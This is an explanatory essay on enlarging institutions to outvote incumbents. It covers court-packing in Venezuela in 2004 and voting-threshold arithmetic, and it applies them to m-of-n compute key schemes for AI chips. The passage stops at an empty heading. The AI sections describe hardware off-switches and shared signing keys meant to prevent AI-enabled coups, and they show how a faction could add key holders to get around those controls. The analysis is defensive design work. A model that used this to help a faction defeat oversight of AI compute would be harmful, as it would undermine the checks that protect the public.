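# Enlarging an Institution's Membership to Outvote Its Incumbents, and the Lesson for AI Compute Keys

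## What enlargement is, and what a compute key scheme is

Enlargement means adding seats to an existing body, such as a court or a central bank's rate-setting committee, while its sitting members stay in office. Governments have used it to win control of bodies whose members they could not dismiss. Enlarging a court this way is usually called court-packing, and governments in Venezuela, Hungary and Turkey have all done it since 2000. Some researchers want a compute key scheme, under which the most powerful AI chips would run only when several independent key holders agree. Somebody may be able to enlarge the group of key holders, as governments have enlarged courts.

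An invented broadcasting board has nine members and decides by simple majority. Three members reliably vote with the government. The other six oppose it on anything important, so it loses contested votes six to three, and the constitution protects them from dismissal until their terms end. But an ordinary statute sets the board's size, and the government uses its majority in parliament to raise the number to thirteen. It names four new members within the month and wins the next contested vote seven to six, with all six opponents still on the board.

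An enlargement of this kind takes four steps, and each can go wrong. First, the government has to change the number of seats, which is easy if a statute sets it and harder if a constitution does. Second, it has to control who fills the new seats. If the opposition had named two of the four newcomers, the government would have lost the next vote by eight to five. *Court-packing and democratic decay* (Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri, 2023) makes much the same point about courts, where packing needs seats to fill and the governing party often controls the choice of judges.

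The government then has to fill the seats quickly, while it is still in office. Czechia's Supreme Administrative Court grew from thirteen judges in 2003 to thirty-three in 2020, a far bigger increase than the invented board's. Yet Kosař and Šipulová (2023), in *Comparative court-packing*, do not count it as packing. The growth took more than seventeen years, several presidents and ministers of justice shared the appointments, and the court's chief justice had to consent.

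Last, the new members have to vote as the government hopes. They did in Argentina, where President Carlos Menem enlarged the Supreme Court from five judges to nine in 1990. His majority ruled for him so reliably that Argentines came to call it "automatic". But Kosař and Šipulová acknowledge that judges may take a packed seat and then disappoint the politician who gave it to them.

### The terms

The incumbents are the members already sitting when the seats are added, and the enlarging party is the government, party or coalition that adds them. The number of members is n, and the threshold, m (k in some sources), is the number who must agree before the body acts. Enlarging the invented board raised n from 9 to 13 and m from 5 to 7.

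The threshold moved there because "a majority" is a proportional threshold, a share of n, so the number of votes it requires rises as n grows. A fixed threshold is a set number of votes that does not change with n. If the statute had said "five votes" instead of "a majority", the government could have passed its own motions after adding only two members, even with all six incumbents voting against.

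Some enlarging parties need less than a majority. When a decision needs m of n votes, the smallest group that can block it by refusing has n − m + 1 members, which is called the blocking number. Kosař and Šipulová imagine a government with five friendly judges on a court of thirteen. It adds two more and has seven of fifteen, still a minority. If the court needs three fifths of its judges to strike down a statute, those seven can prevent it from doing so, which the original five could not.

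A body's appointment rule determines who fills a seat and by what majority. Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, for example by requiring a supermajority, a delay or a second body's consent. On the invented board, the constitution entrenched the members' tenure but left their number to ordinary statute, which the government used to enlarge the board.

### Why governments add seats

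Enlargement leaves every incumbent in place and reduces only the weight of each vote, whereas dismissal, early retirement and replacement all take a seat away from someone. Governments find enlargement attractive because nobody loses a job and they can usually give an innocent reason for it, such as workload.

Kosař and Šipulová collected cases from around the world and found that adding judges is the most common way to pack a court, in democracies and elsewhere. They suggest that governments perhaps like this method because it looks compatible with the rule of law. Their best-known example is Franklin Roosevelt's 1937 plan for the US Supreme Court, which had ruled against his economic legislation. Roosevelt asked for one extra judge for every sitting justice who had served at least ten years and had not retired at seventy. Six of the nine justices were over seventy, so he would have had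 six nominations at once. He argued that the court was inefficient. The court rebutted this argument and the plan failed, though the outcome was uncertain until the end.

Sometimes the innocent reason for an enlargement is the real one. Congress enlarged the same court in 1807, 1837 and 1863 as new states joined the Union. Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri don't count these as packing, because their definition requires a political purpose. Kosař and Šipulová define packing by its effect, so an irregular change that produces a new majority or restricts the old one qualifies even if nobody intended that result. A historian can reasonably prefer the test of purpose, but someone drafting a rule in advance probably can't, since motives tend to come out late and the people who hold them will deny them.

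### Licences for AI chips

Developers train and run the most capable AI models on very large numbers of specialised chips, whose computing power is called "compute". A compute licence is a signed digital message without which such a chip stops or slows down. It uses a standard cryptographic tool, the key pair. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one.

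Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, develops the idea at the circuit level. The design scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip, and each block controls a simple function that the chip needs, such as addition or data routing. Every block keeps a counter, its usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a random number that it will use only once. The chip's owner sends this number to an authoriser, who signs a licence for that number alone and sends it back. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and adds to the allowance if the signature is valid. Each operation uses one unit, and when the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the function it controls.

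The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. The chip stops by default because a smuggler could shield it and keep it off the internet, where no "off" signal would reach it. A chip that needs regular permission will stop wherever it is once that permission runs out. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such blocks would take up about half a per cent of the area of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

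This gives a good deal of power to whoever holds the private key. *Resourced Authority*, a theoretical model of how the public might govern AI agents, calls the signing key "the locus of governance authority" (*Resourced Authority*, 2026). Petrie leaves open who should hold the key, mentioning national regulators and the parties to an international agreement as candidates, but does recommend requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use it, as a defence against theft.

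### From one key to m of n

An m-of-n compute key scheme builds that cooperation into the licence. Each of the n key holders, which may be people or institutions, has a key or a share of one, and a chip accepts a licence only if m of them have signed. With nine holders and a threshold of six, any six can let the chips run and any four can stop them by refusing to sign. The chip also needs a way to check whose signatures count, such as a stored signer list.

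A three-part series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" gives the fullest account of who might hold the keys. These guarantees would put an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing and can enforce rules on it. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes operating licences that a majority of a set of governments, or all of them, would have to sign. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could have the power to write its rules.

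The threshold can vary by decision. In the second part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), k of n parties must approve changes to the rules. An update to the whole system needs a supermajority, while adjusting a setting within an agreed range might need only a smaller majority. In the basic arrangement of the third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), all the approvers, probably major states, must sign any new set of rules. The rules lapse after a period such as three months unless some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extends them. Under this arrangement, one holder could veto a change but could not by itself make the existing rules lapse.

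Other proposals apply the same principle only to the start of a very large training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls this multiparty control. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares it to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons, under which no officer can act alone.

### What the shared keys are for

The main purpose of a compute key scheme is to keep one person or faction from using frontier computing power alone. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains the danger. Rulers have always depended on other people, such as soldiers, who can refuse orders, and civil servants, who can delay or talk to the press. AI systems that surpass human experts could do much of these people's work without refusing. If the leaders of an AI company, or a head of state, had exclusive access to such systems, they could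 use them as an enormous workforce to design weapons, break into military networks and plan a seizure of power, with few other humans in a position to notice. Senior figures also influence how a project divides its compute, so they could direct more of it to their own ends.

Forethought acknowledges that this depends on AI well beyond what existed when the report came out in April 2025. To spread both access and decisions, the report recommends independent boards, contracts that give companies and governments a veto over each other's most dangerous projects, and international agreements. For autonomous weapons, it suggests that several people should have to approve orders to large groups of them, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective. An m-of-n licence would apply the same idea to chips, since a leader who ignored the board would still lack the required signatures.

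Sharing the keys also protects against misuse of the licences, because anyone who could grant them alone could also withhold them and shut down a rival's data centres. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disabling, and a political one, since many states would not accept a single point of leverage over their chips. Petrie and colleagues concede that a worldwide system for controlling compute would have "significant potential for abuse", and their main safeguard is to require several major states to approve every rule. Both protections depend on the holders being independent of one another, since six signatures from people who answer to the same government give about as much protection as one.

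### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

No m-of-n scheme for AI chips appears to be in operation. In April 2026 Ansari graded twenty hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale of readiness. Multiparty control of training runs got the lowest grade, "speculative", and had no prototype. Off-switches built into the chip got the next grade up, for mechanisms that still need research and development. The nearest product on the market is Intel On Demand, which resembles the single-key licence and turns on processor features for customers who pay.

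International agreements on AI are no further along. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight, all of which are still proposals. Three include licences that a chip can check offline, and four would have an authority approve training runs in advance.

The bills before the US Congress would not create shared keys. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to verify the location of advanced chips, to catch smuggling, and in mid-November 2026 it was still a candidate for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reported in July on a bipartisan bill that would give control to one department instead of sharing it. Homeland Security could order developers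 to throttle or shut down models that cost $100 million or more to train.

The design is still open, including the part that the invented board got wrong. Ansari lists the choice of signatories among the unsolved problems, along with what should happen when one of them does not answer. Suppose the designers settle on nine holders and a fixed threshold of six, and write strong protections against removing any holder. A faction controls three of the keys. If it can get three more of its own people added as holders, it has six signatures and can license whatever it likes. The six original holders outside the faction keep their keys and their legal protection, but that protection does not stop the faction because it only covers removal.

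## How many new seats it takes

The faction with three of nine keys needed only three new holders to reach a fixed threshold of six signatures. Under a two-thirds rule, it would have needed nine, even though both rules require six signatures when there are nine holders.

Let c be the number of sitting members the enlarging party controls and s the number of seats it adds. Suppose at first that every member casts one vote, no incumbent changes sides, and every new member is loyal to the party. The main example is a body of nine in which the party controls four members and a decision takes six votes. The party is two votes short and its five opponents are one vote short, so neither side can act without support from the other.

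### Winning the votes

Under a simple majority, the party has to outnumber its opponents by one. It will have c + s votes and they will still have n − c, so it needs c + s = n − c + 1, which gives

s = n − 2c + 1.

With four of nine members, the party needs two new seats to win six to five. With three, it needs four new seats, as the government did on the invented broadcasting board. Sen (2021) did this calculation for the Democrats in *Written Testimony* for a presidential commission on the US Supreme Court. Democratic presidents had appointed three of the nine justices, and a bill then before Congress proposed exactly four new seats. A party that also holds the chair needs one seat fewer if the chair has a casting vote in a tie.

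Under a fixed threshold, each loyal newcomer brings the party a full vote closer:

s = m − c.

In the main example that is 6 − 4 = 2, and the party can act with six votes of eleven.

A proportional threshold moves away as the party approaches it. If a decision takes a share θ of all members, the party needs c + s ≥ θ(n + s). Collecting the terms in s gives

s ≥ (θn − c)/(1 − θ),

rounded up to a whole number. For two thirds this simplifies to 2n − 3c, which is six seats in the main example, for ten votes of fifteen. Each new seat brings one vote but raises the threshold by two thirds of a vote, so it closes only a third of a vote of the gap. The party starts two votes short and therefore needs six seats. At three quarters it would need eleven, and at nine tenths forty-one.

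The party needs two new seats if the founders set the voting threshold at "six" and six new seats if they set it at "two thirds". Two thirds of nine is six, so while the body still has nine members, nobody could tell from its votes which rule the founders wrote.

### What the incumbents lose

Under a 6-of-9 rule, it takes four members to block a decision (9 − 6 + 1 = 4), so the five opponents can stop any decision with a vote to spare. Under a 6-of-11 rule, it takes six. The five opponents still vote, but they can't stop anything the other six agree on.

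European governments faced this problem in 1994, though they were not trying to pack the institution. Countries had different numbers of votes in the Council of the European Union, and many decisions needed 54 of the 76 votes. Austria, Finland, Norway and Sweden were due to join, which would have raised the total to 90. According to a British government statement to the House of Lords (1994), the blocking minority was 23 votes and would rise to 37 if the treaty's threshold of 54 was not amended. The other governments favoured a blocking minority of 27, which would raise the threshold to 64 and keep it at about 71 per cent of the votes. Britain wanted to keep the blocking minority at 23, which would have required a threshold of 68.

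A growing body can keep the number of votes needed to pass a decision, the share of the total that number represents, or the number of votes needed to block, but not all three. The European Union grew to fifteen members, and European Voice reported that the other states had insisted on a blocking minority of 26 votes out of 87, which preserves the share.

New members can break a veto without being loyal to anyone. In *Gaining Power through Enlargement*, Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2009) tested an example with three players who have 3, 2 and 2 votes and need five to pass a proposal. The strong player has a veto because the other two have only four votes between them. If a fourth player joins with one vote and the threshold stays at five, the other three can pass a proposal without the strong player. The researchers had 160 students bargain over how to divide 120 points, some under these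 two rules and some under a third. Theory predicted that the enlargement would raise a weak player's average earnings from 1 point to about 30, and earnings did move in the predicted direction.

Political scientists often measure a member's influence with the Penrose–Banzhaf index, which is the probability that the member's vote decides the outcome if everyone else votes by tossing a coin. At 6-of-9, a member is decisive when exactly five of the other eight vote yes, which happens in 56 of 256 cases, or 22 per cent. At 6-of-11, the figure is 252 of 1,024, or 25 per cent. By this measure, the enlargement increases every incumbent's influence, even though five incumbents voting together can no longer block a decision.

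Brams and Affuso (1976), in *Power and size*, called such gains the "paradox of new members" and found real instances in the European Community and the US Electoral College. But in a packed body, the gain comes from treating each member's vote as a separate coin toss. If the party's members always vote together, each opponent is decisive in one case in eight before the enlargement and never afterwards. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, use such indices but acknowledge that the indices leave out political ties between members. Those ties largely determine the outcome of packing, so it makes more sense to count blocs.

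### Adding seats to get a veto

A party that only wants to stop the body from acting, like the government with five friendly judges of thirteen, needs enough seats to keep the other members from reaching the voting threshold. If it controls only two of the nine members, the other seven can reach the required six votes without it.

If the threshold is fixed at six votes, the party can never get a veto by adding seats, because the seven others can still cast the six votes needed, however large the body becomes.

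Under a two-thirds threshold the seven votes stay the same while the number required climbs. One new seat makes ten members and a threshold of seven, which the others can just reach. A second makes eleven members and a threshold of eight, and the party has its veto. In general it needs

s > (n − c)/θ − n,

which for two thirds comes to more than (n − 3c)/2. Under a simple majority a tie is enough to block, so the party needs n − 2c new seats, one fewer than it needs to win.

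Against this party, a two-thirds threshold is a good defence against takeover but a poor one against obstruction, because the party needs twelve new seats to win votes by itself and only two to gain a veto. A fixed threshold of six has the opposite effect. Four new seats let the party act alone, with six votes of thirteen, but it can't gain a veto however many seats it adds.

Another weakness of a fixed threshold is that two opposing groups can each act alone once n reaches twice m. If the threshold is six and a party with three of nine members adds three more, the party has six of the twelve votes and the other members have the remaining six, so neither group can stop the other. Kaczmarek and Rothe (2023), in *Controlling weighted voting games by deleting or adding players*, point out how easily this happens when members join and the threshold stays fixed, which is partly why they study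 thresholds that grow with the total vote. On a court, the two groups could issue contradictory rulings, and with compute keys, each could license its own chips.

### When everyone has to agree

Requiring all three holders to sign gives each a veto, which makes unanimity seem the safest rule. But if the rule is written as "three holders must sign," adding a fourth holder removes those vetoes, because any three can then sign without the other.

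If an action requires three signatures, adding three holders turns a 3-of-3 scheme into a 3-of-6 scheme. The new holders can then act without any of the original ones, and blocking an action takes four holders instead of one. A party that already controls one of the original three seats needs only two new ones.

If every holder must sign, the same enlargement raises the requirement to 6-of-6. The newcomers can't authorise anything by themselves, however many there are (with θ = 1, the formula for a proportional threshold divides by zero). But each newcomer gets a veto, so an outsider who wants to paralyse the scheme needs only one new seat.

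The extreme case is a fixed blocking number, which Britain wanted to keep in 1994. If any b members can always block, each new seat raises the threshold by one vote, so the party never gets closer to winning, but it gains a veto with b − c new seats.

The table shows the results. Before any seats are added, a simple majority requires five of the nine votes, three quarters requires seven, and every other rule requires six.

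| Rule | New seats to win votes | Party with 4 of 9 | New seats to get a veto | Party with 2 of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | n − 2c + 1 | 2 (6 of 11) | n − 2c | 5 (7 of 14) |
| Two thirds | 2n − 3c | 6 (10 of 15) | more than (n − 3c)/2 | 2 (4 of 11) |
| Any share θ, here three quarters | at least (θn − c)/(1 − θ) | 11 (15 of 20) | more than (n − c)/θ − n | 1 (3 of 10) |
| Fixed threshold m = 6 | m − c | 2 (6 of 11) | adding seats never works | never |
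| Fixed blocking number b = 4 | adding seats never works | never | b − c | 2 (4 of 11) |

### Panels, quorums and unequal votes

Many courts decide most cases in panels. For those cases, the formula uses the panel's size and the number of seats the party holds on it. A party with two of nine members needs six new seats for a majority of the whole body. But suppose the party cares most about election disputes, and a panel of three that includes one of its members hears all of them. Two new seats on that panel give the party three votes of five, without any change to the rest of the body.

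Drawing panels by lot makes this harder. With four friendly members of nine, a random panel of three has a friendly majority about 40 per cent of the time. Adding two loyal members raises that only to 58 per cent, although the party then has a majority of the full body. But if a friendly president of the court chooses the panels, the party may need no new seats at all, since two of its four members are enough to control a panel of three.

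A quorum, the number of members who must be present for an institution to act, is also a threshold. Bills introduced in 2021, 2023 and 2026 would each have enlarged the US Supreme Court from nine justices to thirteen and raised its quorum from six to eight, according to *Legislation to Expand the Supreme Court*, a list kept by Supreme 13, a group that campaigns for enlargement. If the quorum stayed at six, a new majority of seven could sit without the other six justices. With a quorum of eight, the majority would need one more justice, and six opponents could in principle stop the court from sitting by staying away.

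Where members have unequal votes, one new seat can be enough to take over. Kaczmarek and Rothe give the example of a body whose members have 5, 1 and 1 votes, with a threshold of four sevenths, or four votes. The largest member decides everything. Adding a newcomer with ten votes raises the threshold to ten, so the newcomer now decides everything and the member with five votes has no influence. The party should therefore count votes, because the number of seats may be a very poor guide to who has control.

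Some bodies also apply two tests at once. Most decisions of the Council of the European Union need the support of 55 per cent of the member states, currently 15 of 27, and those states must contain 65 per cent of the population. Several very small allies would bring a bloc closer to the required number of states but would hardly help it pass the population test.

### New members who may not be loyal

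So far every new member has voted as the party hoped. Let p be the probability that a new member does so on a given vote, independently of the others. Under a fixed threshold, the party then needs (m − c)/p new seats to reach the threshold on average. Under a proportional one, each seat brings p votes on average and raises the threshold by θ, so the party needs

s ≥ (θn − c)/(p − θ),

and this works only if p is greater than θ.

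In the main example, with p = 0.8 and the threshold fixed at six, two new members give the party a 64 per cent chance of winning a contested vote, because both have to be loyal. With three new members the chance is 90 per cent, and with four it is 97 per cent, because the party still needs only two of them to be loyal.

Under a two-thirds threshold, a party that adds six members needs all six to be loyal. If each new member is loyal with probability p = 0.8, this happens 26 per cent of the time. Adding twelve members raises the chance of success only to 56 per cent, and the party must add fifteen to reach the threshold on average. If p is 0.6, which is below two-thirds, the chance stays under one in ten however many members the party adds.

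Loyalty may also fade. Sen cites research on "ideological drift", in which some US justices gradually move away from their initial preferences, so a value of p that suits the party in the first year may not last. The figures also assume that new members defect independently. If the same officials choose all of them from the same circle, those members may well defect together over the same issue, and spare seats would then protect the party less than these figures suggest.

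### The other side's turn

If a party adds only as many seats as it needs, its opponents can later undo its majority in the same way. In the main example, the opponents have five of eleven votes after the enlargement under a simple majority. If they come to power and can add seats, they need 11 − 10 + 1 = 2, which gives them seven of thirteen. A side facing a majority of one always needs two new seats.

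Under a two-thirds threshold, each side must double the size of the body to take control from the other. If the party has ten of fifteen seats, its five opponents need fifteen new seats to reach twenty of thirty. The party would then have to add thirty more to win the body back. Presumably one side eventually stops because adding more seats becomes too burdensome or absurd. Under a fixed threshold of six, if the party has six of eleven seats, its opponents need only one new seat. Each side then has six of twelve votes and can act alone.

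Critics of enlarging the US Supreme Court have warned that it would grow without limit. Sen and three colleagues simulated a century of tit-for-tat enlargement, assuming that a party would add seats about half the time when it held the presidency and the Senate but had appointed fewer justices than its rival. The median court had about 23 members after fifty years and 39 after a hundred. That is more growth than seven further enlargements, the median number, would produce at two seats each, presumably because deaths and retirements also shift the balance between enlargements. A later version of the work, *The Endgame of Court-Packing* (Rozema, Epps and colleagues, 2023), also found that the number of seats would probably quadruple within a century. Most of that growth would come after the politicians who began the cycle had left office. The paper also found that a party starting with a minority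 of seats would control the court in a meaningfully larger share of years if it began the cycle, despite the retaliation.

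## Enlargement by ordinary law: Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal, 2004

At the start of 2004, Venezuela's highest court, the Supreme Tribunal of Justice, had twenty justices. *Rigging the Rule of Law* (Human Rights Watch, 2004), which draws on interviews in Caracas with justices, officials and legislators, reports that Venezuelan lawyers generally believed ten justices supported President Hugo Chávez and ten opposed him. The even split therefore seems to rest on reputation.

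The same justices had much broader support at first. The assembly that drafted Venezuela's 1999 constitution chose all twenty in March 2000, by at least two thirds of its votes. Almost everybody wanted new courts at the time, and in a 1998 survey only 0.8 per cent of Venezuelans had expressed confidence in the old ones. The agreement didn't last, and over the next four years Chávez's opponents tried to remove him through a coup, a national strike and a petition for a recall referendum.

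The petition reached the tribunal in March 2004. The National Electoral Council had rejected 876,017 of its 2,708,510 signatures, which left the opposition with too few. Opponents of Chávez held two of the three seats in the Electoral Chamber, one of the tribunal's six chambers. It ruled that the signatures were valid and the referendum should go ahead. A week later the Constitutional Chamber, where Chávez's supporters had a majority, decided that it could review the ruling and overturned it. The opposition had to collect signatures again. It got its referendum later that year, and Chávez stayed in office.

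The government had won in March, but it could not rely on the tribunal. In August 2002 a narrow majority of the justices had refused to open a criminal case against four generals accused of joining the coup. The government also could not easily replace the justices who had ruled against it. The constitution gave each justice a single twelve-year term, and removing one required two thirds of the National Assembly, where the governing coalition had only a slim majority.

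### Two changes in one law

In May 2004 the Assembly passed a new Organic Law of the Supreme Tribunal, which raised the number of justices from twenty to thirty-two. Chávez signed it the next day.

The law also changed the appointment rule. Article 8 of the Asamblea Nacional de Venezuela's *Ley Orgánica del Tribunal Supremo de Justicia* (2004) first requires a nominee to win the votes of two thirds of the Assembly's members. If the nominee falls short in three consecutive sessions, a fourth session can make the appointment by simple majority. Each session requires only three working days' notice, so a coalition with a bare majority could complete all four in under three weeks. It therefore had little reason to bargain with the opposition over candidates it could eventually appoint alone.

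Every sitting justice had received at least two thirds of the vote. Venezuelan jurists disagreed about whether the constitution required this, according to Human Rights Watch's *Separation of Powers Under Assault*, a chapter of the 2004 report. But the practice had given the opposition a say in who joined the tribunal.

The government needed both the twelve new seats and the new appointment rule. If it had added the seats but kept the two-thirds vote, it would have needed opposition support to fill them. If the two sides had agreed to take six each, the tribunal would have gone from ten against ten to sixteen against sixteen. If the government had changed only the appointment rule, it would have had to wait for justices to leave, and most of their twelve-year terms were still to run.

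In December 2004 the coalition filled all twelve new seats and five vacancies on a single day. Three of the vacancies had belonged to justices behind the rulings that most angered the government. Those justices left after the same law made removal easier. Human Rights Watch reported at the time that the coalition chose the new justices by simple majority and kept their names from opposition legislators until the vote.

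Seventeen is the smallest possible majority of thirty-two. The 2004 law requires the votes of more than half of all members for a decision, so the newcomers could decide any case before the full court even if all fifteen remaining incumbents voted against them. Many of those incumbents were friendly to the government. If the ten-ten split was right and the three justices who had angered the government were all opponents, the government side now had between twenty-five and twenty-seven votes.

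Under the same assumptions, the government could have taken control of the tribunal without the new seats. If the Assembly had left the tribunal at twenty seats and filled only the five vacancies, the government would have had between thirteen and fifteen votes, a comfortable majority, though it would still have needed the new appointment rule. The twelve extra seats gave the government a bigger margin and, when the law passed in May, a way to a majority that did not depend on anyone leaving.

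The coalition also sought loyal justices. Just before the list came out, the pro-government legislator Pedro Carreño promised that there would be no "own goals" this time and that nobody on it would act against the government. *The Courts*, a chapter of a 2008 Human Rights Watch report, records that one new seat went to Luis Velázquez Alvaray, a legislator who had been one of the law's main sponsors.

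On the same day the Assembly named thirty-two substitute justices, who sit when a regular justice is on leave or has to withdraw from a case. Substitutes had taken part in both rulings the government most resented. In the generals' case the court had excluded two pro-Chávez justices and seated substitutes in their place, and one of the three signers of the Electoral Chamber's March 2004 ruling was a substitute. A party with a majority of the regular justices can therefore lose it in cases where substitutes sit.

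### Two seats in each chamber

Under the majority formula, a government with ten of twenty votes needs one new seat. Venezuela's government added twelve because the tribunal's six chambers decide nearly everything. The full court deals mainly with running the judiciary and with whether to put presidents and other high officials on trial. The law gave each chamber two more seats, so the Constitutional Chamber grew from five justices to seven and the other five chambers from three to five.

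The government had one friendly justice of three in the Electoral Chamber, so it needed both new seats for a majority. In June 2004 Human Rights Watch expected this chamber to be the main target, because it would hear any further dispute over the referendum. Its two opposition justices left that summer, so in December, after the referendum was over, the coalition filled four of the chamber's five seats.

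The government already had a majority in the Constitutional Chamber, so the two new seats made that majority safer but did not change who won. If the chamber was split three to two before the law and five to two after it, the opposition would have needed two justices to change sides to win a case, instead of one.

The extra safety was worth having because the Constitutional Chamber can, under article 5, strike down national laws and presidential decrees, settle conflicts between the other chambers and, in some circumstances, overturn their judgments. The government had already benefited from the chamber's power over another chamber in March 2004. As long as the government held the Constitutional Chamber, it could probably have tolerated a hostile majority elsewhere, though there would have been more public quarrels between chambers.

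### Workload and bias

Supporters of the law said the justices had too much work. Human Rights Watch asked four sitting justices and one former justice about this, and all five said that only two or three of the six chambers had trouble keeping up. One of the five was the tribunal's president, Iván Rincón Urdaneta, whom lawyers considered an ally of Chávez. The only reason he gave for adding justices to the other chambers was that they could help with administrative tasks.

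Human Rights Watch relied on interviews for this, but later case counts support what the justices said. The counts come from the *Informe alternativo al cuarto informe periódico de la República Bolivariana de Venezuela* (2015), which Un Estado de Derecho, an association of Venezuelan law professors and practising lawyers, submitted to the UN Human Rights Committee. From 2005 to 2013, the Political-Administrative Chamber, which hears disputes with public bodies, issued 22,813 decisions, the Constitutional Chamber 20,798 and the Electoral Chamber 1,863.

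That works out at about 507 decisions a year for each seat in the Political-Administrative Chamber, 330 in the Constitutional Chamber and 41 in the Electoral Chamber. Even with its original three seats, the Electoral Chamber would have had only 69 per seat. More than four fifths of its decisions were procedural or ended the case without ruling on the claim. Decisions vary in difficulty, and these figures come from after the enlargement, but workload still seems unlikely to justify two more justices there.

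The law also contained a better remedy for backlogs, one that left the court's permanent majority unchanged. When a hundred cases pile up in a chamber, article 2 allows the full court to create a special chamber with one regular justice and two temporary ones, whom it chooses by a two-thirds vote. The special chamber closes once it has decided the last case.

The government's better argument was that some justices were biased. Government supporters said opposition justices were ignoring the law to help their own side, and pointed to the generals' case. Human Rights Watch itself called that ruling "highly questionable" and accepted that political convictions might have influenced some judges. A government that has just survived a coup has a real grievance if judges protect the people who took part in it.

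But that grievance is a reason to look for impartial judges, and a two-thirds vote is a fairly good way to find them because both sides have to accept the candidate. The coalition instead allowed judges to be appointed without the other side's support, and Carreño's remark about own goals suggests that the coalition wanted judges who would reliably vote its way.

### What protected the number

The constitution does not appear to have fixed the number of justices. Human Rights Watch describes it as creating a court "with twenty seats", but the National Assembly has changed the number by statute three times, in 2004, 2022 and 2026. Human Rights Watch objected on constitutional grounds to how the Assembly passed the 2004 law and to how the law let the Assembly remove justices, but it did not claim that the constitution required twenty.

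The tribunal's size was set by an organic law, a type of law that governs the structure of state institutions. Human Rights Watch reads the constitution as requiring a two-thirds vote to change such a law, but the coalition passed the 2004 law by simple majority. It also changed the substance of the text after the Assembly had voted on it, and merged articles to avoid a full discussion of each.

The tribunal itself had to decide whether the enlargement was lawful. Several prominent jurists challenged the law soon after Chávez signed it. The new justices did not arrive until December, so the old tribunal had about seven months to rule. But the Constitutional Chamber hears challenges to national laws, and the government already had a majority there. After three years, the court dismissed the challenges on procedural grounds, reasoning that the petitioners had lost interest because they had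 filed nothing for over a year. One justice told Human Rights Watch that the petitioners had finished their submissions and were waiting for the court.

Before that, the petitioners had asked three justices, including the law's sponsor, Velázquez Alvaray, to withdraw because they held seats that the law had created. All three stood to lose their jobs if the law was struck down, but the court refused, saying that nobody could doubt their honour. A two-thirds rule for changing a court's size gives little protection if the enlarged court decides whether anybody broke it.

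### How the enlarged tribunal ruled

According to Caracas Chronicles' *What's the 45,475th stripe to a tiger* (2015), the government had gone 45,474 cases at the tribunal without a defeat since 2004. That number matches the total in a study that Venezuelan lawyers published in 2014 and Un Estado de Derecho summarised the following year. The researchers counted every decision from 2005 to 2013 in the three chambers that review public authorities, but most of those decisions were not court victories for the government.

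In the Political-Administrative Chamber, for instance, only 1,887 of the 22,813 decisions, or about 8 per cent, settled the substance of a claim. In the Constitutional Chamber, only 9 per cent dealt directly with challenges to the acts of public authorities, and the challengers at least partly won 7 per cent of those. Most of the rules the chamber annulled came from states and municipalities. The next table shows results for the types of case with clear numbers in the summary. All but the last row come from the Political-Administrative Chamber.

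| Type of case, 2005–2013 | Decided | Applicant won at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to annul an administrative act | 1,197 | 118 (10%) |
| Claims for money from public bodies | 363 | 89 (25%) |
| Urgent orders sought by private parties against public bodies | 966 | 17 (2%) |
| Urgent orders sought by public bodies against private parties | 100 | 99 (99%) |
| Disputes over elections to public office (Electoral Chamber) | 50 | 12 (24%) |

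Public bodies did lose some cases. The two rows on urgent orders are the most informative, because the chamber granted almost every request from public bodies and almost none from the other side. That gap of 97 percentage points would be hard to explain even if public bodies asked only when they had a strong case.

The lawyers' conclusion is narrower than the slogan. They found that the Political-Administrative Chamber never ruled against a policy that mattered to the government, such as expropriation or currency controls. Its rulings against public bodies mostly concerned employment disputes, fines and small sums in damages. The Constitutional Chamber never found that the president had violated anyone's constitutional rights, though it did uphold two challenges to presidential decrees, one on ports and one on the state's legal office. Nine of the twelve successful election cases were between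 the government's side and the opposition, and the government's side won eight of those.

The study has no figures from before 2005, so it cannot show how much the enlarged tribunal differed from the divided one. It also cannot separate the effect of the twelve new seats from that of the five vacancies. The researchers openly criticized the government and chose which policies to count as important. The figures also depend on who was still willing to sue. The Electoral Chamber decided twelve disputes over public elections in 2008 and one in 2013, perhaps because people with good cases had given up. The summary also has a few minor errors, such as giving the number of these election rulings as 50 in one place and 54 in another.

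Individual rulings also fit this pattern, with exceptions. In 2007 the tribunal declined to examine Chávez's plan to rewrite much of the constitution until after the referendum on it. More than a year after RCTV, a television channel critical of the government, lost its licence and went off the air, the tribunal had not made a final ruling on whether this was legal. But in October 2005 it ruled that the attorney general could not sue the newspaper *El Universal* over a hostile editorial.

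The effect on other courts may have been larger. Six of the tribunal's justices form a Judicial Commission, which appoints and removes lower-court judges. In 2004 about 80 per cent of the country's 1,732 judges held provisional or temporary posts and had little protection from dismissal. Velázquez Alvaray became the commission's president and oversaw the removal of 400 judges. The seventeen appointments in December 2004 thus gave the government influence over hundreds of lower-court posts without enlarging those courts.

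Some of the justices probably also believed in what they were doing. Figueroa García-Herreros (2019), in *Derecho, dominación y hegemonía*, reconstructs a legal theory behind the Constitutional Chamber's rulings. In that theory, law is a tool in a political struggle, and the tribunal's role is to help a socialist project succeed. Justices who hold that view have less reason to drift away from the government that appointed them.

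### From thirty-two to twenty and back

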